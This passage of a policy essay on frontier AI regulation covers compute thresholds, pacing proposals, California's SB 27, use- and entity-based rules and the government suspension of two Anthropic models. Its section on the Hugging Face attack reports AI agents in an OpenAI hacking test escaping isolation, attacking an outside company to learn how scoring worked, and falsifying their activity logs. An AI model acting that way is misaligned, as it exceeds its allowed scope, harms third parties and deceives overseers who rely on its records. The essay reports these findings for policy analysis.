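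A stricter law would require developers to get permission before training, so the regulator would have to decide before there was a model to test. It could inspect the developer's security, its safety plan and the size of the run, and use scaling laws to forecast the result. Those laws forecast how well a model will predict text, which is only loosely related to abilities such as designing a virus, and Caputo notes that models sometimes show abilities nobody forecast. A staged permit would suit this problem better. The developer would test the unfinished model at set points and need approval to continue.

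The strictest power is to halt a run that has already begun. California legislators proposed several forms of this power on 7 December 2026. Their package includes emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI and a temporary moratorium on AI that improves itself (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026).

OpenAI has shown that a company can pause training. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) that in August 2026 the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. After a research model later gained limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that its frontier models have since been trained without live internet access, and that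 a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Developers can also afford to halt a training run. They save copies of a model during training, so they can resume from the last copy and lose little work. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for 11 days at $2 an hour each would cost about $53 million, or less if the company used some of them for other work. Losing time to competitors is the greater drawback. Anthropic accepted some of that loss in November, when it put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

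Both companies paused voluntarily and chose when to stop and resume. A regulator would have to learn that something was wrong and then check that the company had really stopped. The pauses refute the objection that halting a run is technically impossible or ruinous, but they are little evidence of whether a company would obey an order it thought mistaken.

### How thresholds fail

Most of these forms of oversight need a rule about which runs they cover. The rule is usually based on training computation, because developers can estimate it in advance and others can check it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that computation is a proxy for ability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that either proxy can be wrong.

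Algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that this requirement halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that first took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ two years later, and would soon fall below even the EU threshold with its abilities unchanged.

**Reasoning at the time of use.** If a model writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, instead of 500, the answer is about a hundred times as expensive and often better, but the total computation used to train the model stays the same. Caputo thinks the EU act, which refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, would have to be read quite broadly to cover this.

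A small model distilled from a large one can stay far below the EU's training compute threshold. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a fifth of the threshold, even if the large model took 10²⁶ FLOP. A law can close part of this gap by also counting the computation used to generate the training data, but someone then has to trace where the data came from.

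**Many small runs.** A developer could train several specialised models, each below the threshold, and send each question to the most suitable one. It could also improve an existing model in small steps. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have addressed the second method by treating a covered model as a new one if someone trained it further with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a cost above $10 million. Developers could still have taken smaller steps.

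A developer can report a lower figure for the same training run by changing how it counts operations. If its chips run at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, counting the operations they actually performed might give 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while multiplying their running time by their maximum speed would give 10²⁶. Chips can also do more operations per second by using less precise numbers, so lawmakers have to decide whether those operations count in full.

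A threshold can also cover too many models. As chips get cheaper, more companies will be able to afford 10²⁶ FLOP, including some whose models are far from the frontier. The final version of SB 1047 therefore covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train, so the law would stop covering developers as their training costs fell below that amount. The May 2024 version had addressed the opposite problem by also covering any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024, so that efficient developers could not avoid the law by using less compute. The final version dropped that provision.

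These failures are a good reason not to treat the threshold as a measure of danger. They matter less if crossing it only obliges a developer to talk to the regulator, which can then examine the model itself. Under Executive Order 14110, the threshold was the only test for general-purpose models, pending a better one from the Commerce Department. The EU act presumes that a model above its threshold poses systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its test results, the quality of its data or its number of users, which makes the act harder to evade than a threshold alone would be.

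### Who can change the number?

A legislature can write the threshold into the statute or let an agency set it. A threshold in a statute is slower to change but has more democratic authority and is harder to challenge in court.

The rules differ in how much power they give agencies to change the thresholds. The European Commission may change the compute threshold and add new indicators as algorithms and hardware improve. The executive order went further and let the Commerce Department choose any set of technical conditions. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the FLOP threshold starting in 2027, but only a new statute could have changed the $100 million cost floor. SB 53 leaves changes to the legislature, with yearly advice from a state department.

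In 2024, the US Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, the doctrine under which courts usually accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Under the Court's major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. A company could use the end of deference or the major questions doctrine to challenge an agency that tried to stretch an old threshold to cover reasoning or distillation. Congress can reduce this risk by stating plainly that the agency may change what the threshold measures as well as its value.

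### Amodei's speed limit

The proposals of late 2026 go beyond asking which models to supervise. They would limit how fast developers improve them. Amodei first called for this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and on 30 November he set out five principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026):

1. Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or deploying it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
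2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models, and the government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Developers would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement.
5. The law would moderate the pace of the whole industry.

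*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei wants a well-defined procedure for decisions to block a model, so that officials cannot make them arbitrarily or in secret. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that, for his fifth principle, he suggests capability thresholds that a model could cross only with matching gains in safety and security.

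The fourth principle is the most novel. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to build its successor. If each new model speeds up work on the next, the gaps between models could become too short for safety tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter period to pressure from investors and competitors, though Amodei says it may be extended.

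Engineers can keep using the previous model during a waiting period, so research continues. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated the effect with a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. In September, Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two. The exact figures depend on a speculative forecast, but the mechanism is plausible, because engineers lose little by waiting if the older model is nearly as good.

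Critics who fear superintelligence consider the plan far too weak. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the 14-day promise inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that AI might reach a dangerous level after six more generations of models, in which case the 14-day waits would total 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter, so he wants developers to pause research as soon as possible while the United States seeks an international agreement.

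Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because AI has great benefits. He also believes that developers can build it safely, which is his main point of disagreement with Lifland, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. The waiting period is worthwhile if a few extra months of safety work are enough, but it barely helps if safety work needs many years.

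Enforcement would be hard in either case. Outsiders cannot see which model a company's engineers consult, so inspectors would need records of internal use. A rule against using a model's ideas is even harder to check, because engineers cannot unlearn a good suggestion after reading it.

### Limits on ability instead of computation

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, want developers to agree on limits, which would change over time, to how far AI may exceed human ability, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They also want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before each increase in capability. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

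Such an agreement needs a common measure of ability. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki has proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*, describes it as a shared measure for developers' limits.

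To calculate perplexity, testers show the model a text and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

Perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means that the model's uncertainty was, on average, equal to that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity.

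Measuring perplexity addresses one objection to compute thresholds. If a developer finds a more efficient algorithm, the model predicts better and its perplexity falls, however little computation it used. Developers could also use scaling laws, which forecast the same quantity in a different form, to predict before training whether a model would cross the limit.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic who helped discover those laws, published Anthropic's perplexity figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting perplexity would push developers to use more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at programming or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

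Kaplan's last objection is the most serious. A perplexity limit could stop the most predictable part of training and shift effort to a less predictable part. Gaming may be easier to prevent. For example, a developer could make a model seem less capable by leaving out training data that resembled the test, so an independent tester would have to keep the test texts secret and change them often. Comparisons also have to account for companies dividing text into tokens of different lengths. Perplexity could still be useful alongside tests of the abilities that regulators fear.

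### California's SB 27

California may act before the companies agree on a measure. State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* lists the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups among the bill's sponsors. The most detailed account so far is *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and advised one of the two groups on it.

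From 1 April 2027, the bill would cap the share of a very large developer's computing power that could go to frontier AI research and development, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research. It would also impose a deployment lag, a version of Amodei's waiting period. For a set time after the last change to a model's weights, the developer could test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security, but could not use it to speed up its own frontier research. A developer would count as very large if it had spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past year and had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

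The bill leaves the size of the cap and the length of the lag blank. Developers would publish monthly reports on how they divided their computing power, and California's emergency services office could adjust the caps every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). From July 2027, the office could also limit the rate of progress in other ways. These provisions would largely solve the problem of outdated thresholds, but they would give one state office great power over the industry.

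Unlike a cap on quantity, a cap on the share of computing power used for research lets research computing grow as total capacity grows. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer uses 60 per cent of its computing power for research and the law allows 40 per cent. Its research computing falls by a third at once. If its total capacity doubles every nine months, research computing returns to its old level in a little over five months and then keeps growing, about five months behind where it would have been without the cap. The developer could shorten the delay by serving more customers, which would raise the total from which the share is calculated.

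Lifland and colleagues hope the bill might gain a year, though they call this quite optimistic. Their main worry is that the deployment lag, and possibly the cap, applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which 100,000 H100s could do in under three days. Because algorithms improve so quickly, they think a new model of that size may already be better than the older, larger models that developers could still use during a lag of several months. A developer could then do its research with a series of small new models and avoid the lag entirely. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

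They also point out that developers could make the research share look as small as possible by choosing how to count their operations and which chips to assign to research. Start-ups could do research with a large developer's newest model, without a lag, and sell that developer the results. Independent checks of the monthly reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and until then the regulator could not audit the developers itself. The attorney general could seek fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, or a percentage of worldwide revenue if that was higher, but the bill does not yet specify the percentage.

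Supporters outside that group accept similar risks. In *RTFB* (2026), Mowshowitz, a blogger who reads AI bills closely, endorses the bill because self-improving AI may be less than a year away. He writes that he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, because he feared officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He reports that some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support it, though one OpenAI employee has doubts about capping a share of computing power. He more strongly favours AB 1, a milder bill introduced the same day, which would toughen SB 53 and lower its threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP.

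California has little time to pass SB 27. The legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January, and a law that takes effect in April would normally need a two-thirds vote in both houses. Congress could also override it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that would block state laws on model development for three years. Nobody has formally introduced the draft, but if Congress passed it in 2027, the block would still be in force when California's independent checks were due to begin.

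## Should rules apply to deployment and use instead?

Legislators who regulate training have to guess what a model will do before anyone has used it. Use-based regulation avoids this because its rules depend on what the model is used for. Much existing law treats general-purpose tools this way. For example, governments do not license spreadsheets, but a bank that uses one to discriminate against borrowers breaks the law.

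John deVadoss makes the case for this approach in *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He argues that nobody can recall published model weights, and that a licence to train or publish models would burden only the companies that obey it. He also expects American courts to object, since they have treated computer code as protected speech. He would instead make duties rise with the risk of the use:

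| Use | Example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | Learning or writing with a chatbot | Tell users that it is AI, publish rules of acceptable use and let users report problems |
| Low-risk assistance | Summarising documents | Simple disclosure and basic care with data |
| Decisions about individuals | Sorting job applicants | A written risk assessment, human oversight, and a record of the model's origin, tests and safeguards |
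| Safety-critical work | Supporting a doctor's diagnosis | Tests for that particular use, continuous monitoring, incident reports and sometimes official authorisation |
| Hazardous functions | Faking a voice to defeat a security check | Licensed facilities and verified operators only, or a ban if the main purpose is unlawful |

DeVadoss would enforce these duties at points that a business can hardly avoid when it sells AI to the public, such as app stores, cloud platforms, payment systems and insurers.

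### Context or computing power?

*Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) compares AI models to vehicles. An experienced driver taking a large pickup truck through a city at 10 miles an hour is less dangerous than a teenager driving a small Fiat at 90. Similarly, a small model in a sensitive job can do more harm than a huge one in a laboratory. For instance, a model trained on records from North American hospitals may make mistakes about patients in rural African clinics, however much computation went into training it.

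The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how much harm a simple system can do. The tax authority used a risk-scoring program to help choose which claims to investigate. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. The program was far smaller than any frontier model, so no compute threshold would have covered it.

Road safety law regulates both vehicles and their use. Trucks and Fiats must meet manufacturing standards, their drivers must obey speed limits, and drivers of the heaviest trucks need a special licence. The comparison with vehicles therefore supports Frazier and Reddie less than it seems to. Their own proposal also covers both the model and its use, since they want developers to disclose what data they trained on and assessors to rate a model's suitability for different uses. They accept that compute thresholds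 could still help regulators decide which models to examine more closely.

Use-based rules can last a long time. Tech Policy Press gives the example of HIPAA, the American health-privacy law passed in 1996, which now governs how AI tools handle patients' records. But HIPAA binds hospitals, insurers and their contractors, so it usually doesn't protect the same information when a patient types it into an ordinary chatbot.

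Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* presents the argument that rules on use sound friendlier to business than rules on models but often cover far more businesses. A compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP affects a handful of rich developers, while a rule on hiring software affects every employer that uses it, including small ones with no lawyers.

### One hiring tool under the EU AI Act

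The EU AI Act's high-risk category is the most detailed use-based scheme in law. It covers AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, and AI for listed purposes in eight areas. Those areas include education, employment, policing, migration, and essential services such as credit and public benefits. A system for a listed purpose can be exempt if it does only a narrow or preparatory task, unless it profiles people.

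Suppose a French software firm sells a program that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain buys it. The firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer. The firm cannot call the program merely preparatory, because the program profiles applicants by assessing how well each would do the job. Both companies will have duties under the postponed rules when these begin to apply in December 2027.

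Before selling the program, the firm has to identify how it could harm people and reduce those risks. It must check that its training data is relevant and representative, and look for biases that could lead to discrimination. For example, the program may have learned to mark down gaps in employment, which would hurt mothers who took time off. The firm also has to test the program's accuracy and security, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and design the program so that a person can understand and override its rankings.

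The firm then assesses its own compliance. Unlike a new medicine or aircraft, a hiring tool doesn't need approval from an outside body. The firm signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the tool and registers it in an EU database. After the sale, it must monitor the tool's performance and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. Such incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination could count.

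The supermarket chain has to follow the firm's instructions and put trained people with real authority in charge of oversight. If it controls the data that goes into the program, it must make sure that data suits the purpose. It has to tell applicants that it uses the program and keep the logs for at least six months. If the rankings seem to put applicants at serious risk, it must stop using them and alert the firm and the authorities. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the part the program played in the decision. A city council that bought the same program would also have to assess its effect on people's rights before first using it, but a private employer like the supermarket generally would not.

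A company that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. If the firm added a feature that judged applicants' nervousness from video, it would break the ban on emotion recognition at work, which already applies and, according to the European Commission, covers recruitment.

The scheme makes it possible to find out who caused the discrimination. An investigator could use the documents to see whether the firm checked for the employment-gap problem, and the logs to see whether managers ever overruled the program. The scheme's weak points are that it relies on the firm to assess its own product and on the manager to oversee the program. A manager who has one afternoon to read 500 applications may accept the ranking without checking it.

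### Where general-purpose models escape

Under the EU AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends largely on the purpose its provider states. A developer that offers a chatbot for general use has not stated a high-risk purpose, so its model falls under the act's separate chapter on general-purpose models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that developers of the largest models must, among other duties, report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Those duties do not include checking whether the chatbot ranks job applicants fairly.

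Suppose a supermarket manager pastes 200 CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best ten, instead of using the ranking program. The applicants face the same risk of discrimination, but nobody has tested the chatbot for this task. Under the act, a deployer that changes a system's purpose can become its provider, so the supermarket might take on every duty the French firm had. It is unclear whether one manager's request is enough to change the purpose, and a supermarket could hardly examine a frontier model's training data. The chatbot's developer has to help such a company unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A developer that bans recruitment in its terms of service can therefore leave all the provider's duties to a customer who may never have read those terms.

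Jérémie Harris, a co-founder of the AI security firm Gladstone AI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that nobody can count all the uses of a model like ChatGPT. He called regulating them one by one a "losing game of whac-a-mole", at least for the more extreme risks, according to the record on openparliament.ca. He still wanted rules on uses as well as on models.

Use-based rules can also make developers responsible for policing their customers. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that AI companies are increasingly expected under such rules to monitor their customers, judge their intentions and act against misuse. The companies know the technology better than governments do, but they also profit from each customer they accept.

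### The attack on Hugging Face

Some harm happens before an AI system is released. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply once a system is on the market or in service, and the act exempts most research and testing before then. But a dangerous model can do damage during testing, or a thief can steal its weights.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company was then releasing to the public, and others on an internal model. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download.

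At OpenAI's invitation, outside investigators examined the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for the evaluator METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead, and shared what they learned in more than 70,000 messages and files. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked, even though they recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks. Some agents also falsified their own activity records. The investigators found small falsified passages in about 7 per cent of the records they checked, so a regulator that relies on logs could be misled.

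The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days and had to read most of the material using AI, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they say it withheld nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. The main findings are well supported, because the investigators had the agents' messages and about 1,300 full records of what individual agents did and reasoned. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

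Supporters of use-based rules can reply that running agents inside a company is also a use of AI, and that breaking into someone's computers was already illegal. California has sued OpenAI over the attack. But a lawsuit comes after the damage. Rules that might have prevented it, such as requiring stronger isolation and closer monitoring during tests, must apply to developers before any release, and are worth imposing only on those whose models can hack well. Use-based regulation that covers a developer's own experiments therefore looks much like regulation of models.

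### Testing before release

Testing a finished model before release is a middle course between requiring government approval for the training run and waiting until customers are harmed. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a voluntary version. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified assessment of their hacking abilities. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

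The administration argued over how strict to be. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks secured the 30-day limit and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted to make it mandatory. The order contains a clause stating that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argues that the order laid the groundwork for a workable system but should have required developers to take part.

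The assessment is also narrow, since a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing biological viruses would not be covered. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, Amodei wanted mandatory tests that also checked for help with biological weapons, loss of human control and automated AI research.

Testing a model before release requires predicting how people will use it. A commentary in Fortune (2026) calls complete prediction practically impossible, since a model may later work with tools that did not exist when it was tested, and recommends continuous evaluation in real use. This is a good argument against treating a pass as proof of safety, but a test can still catch dangerous abilities the model already has. The tests themselves also need safety rules, as the Hugging Face attack shows.

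### How Anthropic lost two models in a day

Ten days after the executive order, on 12 June, the Commerce Department went much further and ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

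The two sides disagree about the danger. Sacks said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could let it be used as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It added that no developer can yet make perfect safeguards, so applying the same standard to other models would stop nearly all new releases.

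Commerce probably relied on export-control law, though it did not publish its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department can tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department had often used such letters to block sales of chip technology to China, but never so broadly. Rozenshtein doubts that letting a foreigner use a model on an American server is an export. In January, the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests members thought existing law did not cover it.

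Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the government began easing the order on 26 June, when it let a select group of American companies and agencies use Mythos. It lifted the remaining restrictions four days later, and Fable was back on public sale on 1 July. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that OpenAI did this two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic, and that news of the government's approval for a wider launch came on 8 July.

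Critics of different political views concluded that the United States now had a licensing system without a law establishing one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) recalls an earlier prediction that the executive order would turn into mandatory preapproval. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could play favourites by secretly holding back one company's model while letting a rival release its own. The Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court after labelling the company a supply chain risk. Agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.

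Bullock (2026) makes a more limited criticism in *Congress Should Do Something*. He takes no position on whether Fable was dangerous, but objects that the government had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process. The export-control expert Alasdair Phillips-Robins, quoted by Gizmodo, says that export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products". Their criticism holds whichever side was right about the safeguards. Anthropic had no published standard to meet and no set procedure for contesting the evidence, which the government had described only verbally.

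The episode is also strong evidence against the claim that governments cannot control released models. After one letter, every customer lost access to two closed models in a day. It is less clear whether this made anyone safer, especially if other models could find the same flaws. Chatham House adds that restrictions just before release do not slow the development of the next model, and that cutting off foreign allies makes them less able to test and prepare.

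### Who should be able to block a model?

Members of Congress have proposed replacing this improvised system with a statute. The proposals differ in what happens when a test goes badly.

An evaluator that can only report can examine a model and tell the government or the public what it found. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would have the Energy Department test models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* reports that developers who did not comply would be fined at least $1 million a day. Under the draft Great American AI Act, licensed private auditors would instead assess developers' safety measures. Bullock warns that a developer could hire an auditor, hand over its records and then ignore the auditor's advice, because the draft doesn't clearly give anyone the power to make the developer act.

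Other proposals would let the government block AI systems. The FRONTIER Act, which Digital Policy Alert dates to 23 July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. According to Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the secretary would first have to find in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, though a provisional order could come sooner. On the same day, two congressmen introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Rep. Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would let the homeland security secretary order a slowdown or shutdown and would require developers to be technically able to carry it out.

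By September, senators were discussing a duty of care under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own principles that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

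An evaluator who can only report depends on the developer's cooperation. Wijk and colleagues admit they worried that a report on OpenAI might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but an evaluator with a legal right of access would not have to weigh the risk of losing future invitations.

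An evaluator with the power to block models is more useful in an emergency but does more damage when it is wrong. Suppose developers submit 50 models in a year, two of them dangerous, and the test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models but also fails 10 per cent of safe ones. On average it would fail 1.6 dangerous models and 4.8 safe ones, so three-quarters of the models that failed would be safe. Those mistakes would cause some delay if failing led only to a closer examination, but an indefinite ban would give developers a strong reason to hide evidence or fight the regulator in court.

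A short hold with a deadline, followed by a second examination and a right of appeal, would reduce the harm from these mistakes. It would also help with deVadoss's constitutional objection. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether model weights are speech, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections in case they are. When American officials license speech, courts generally expect clear standards, a prompt decision and quick judicial review, protections Anthropic lacked in June.

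Commerce could make Anthropic withdraw Fable because the company still controlled access to it. Khawam notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers lose this control once they publish a model's weights. DeVadoss treats that loss of control as a reason to regulate use instead, but it is equally a reason to test open-weight models before their release.

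## Should rules bind the company rather than the model?

Rules about training runs miss small models that perform like large ones, and rules about use miss experiments inside a company. A law could cover both by regulating the developer as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Under entity-based regulation, a company takes on duties when it reaches a threshold, such as a level of research spending, and those duties can cover everything risky it does.

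Their sample wording for a statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies develop frontier systems.

### Why a company is a steadier target

In September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before it answers. It beat other frontier models at mathematics and programming, and a much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many of them too. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. A threshold based on OpenAI's spending could have covered o1-mini and whatever OpenAI built next. Legislators would still have to revise it occasionally, but they can follow company budgets more easily than training methods.

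Entity-based laws also don't need to define a "new" model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and extend their models, so a law that requires a report on each new one has to specify how much change makes a model new. An entity-based law could instead require developers to report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities they have found in their systems, and to report major decisions in between.

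Some risks do not come from any single model. A developer might fail to guard a valuable algorithm, or hire a saboteur. It might own one model that is good at acting autonomously but knows nothing about biological weapons, and a weaker model that has the knowledge. The two could be dangerous together even if neither is dangerous alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a procedural failure can make a safe product risky overnight. Product approval suits medicines better than AI models, because a manufacturer's actions rarely make a medicine more dangerous once it has left the factory.

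The approach leaves open how strict the duties should be. A mild law would require developers to disclose how they train, test and guard their models. A stricter one could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or outside auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest would resemble nuclear regulation, with site licences, constant inspection and security clearances for staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not choose among these options, partly because they may disagree with each other.

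A high spending threshold exempts start-ups and lets regulators concentrate their few experts on a handful of companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast this with HB 1709, a Texas bill on AI in hiring, lending and other services. They think a company might have had to write an impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad.

### What a spending threshold misses

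A small developer can still be dangerous. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million in rented chips, so a company could train a model above California's compute threshold while spending far less than $1 billion a year. Salaries and failed experiments add to the cost, but distillation and better algorithms keep making it cheaper to imitate existing models. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no "very good answer" for dangerous models well behind the frontier. They suggest a separate entity-based law if only a few firms make such models, and heavy spending on resilience if many do. They argue that frontier companies would need their own rules even then, because new dangers are likely to appear at the frontier first.

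Companies might also restructure to avoid the threshold. A developer with a research budget of $1.5 billion could split it among three subsidiaries that spend $500 million each. Legislators can prevent this by adding up the spending of companies under common control, as banking law does. With so few companies near the threshold, a regulator would probably notice such a split. Research that a developer buys from an independent start-up is harder to count, because the two have different owners.

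Open-weight models are a bigger problem. An entity-based law can make a large developer test a model before publishing its weights, but it does not cover the many people who later modify copies, since few of them spend close to $1 billion. The law also may not be enforceable against foreign developers who give their models away and need no American customers. A spending threshold therefore works best for regulating closed models and what happens inside large companies.

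California's proposed SB 27 combines the same $1 billion figure with a compute threshold, and the compute threshold creates the loophole that most worries its supporters.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Two state laws already base their rules partly on the company. California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act impose their main duties only on developers that have trained a very large model and have high revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this general kind of hybrid a sensible intermediate step.

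| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
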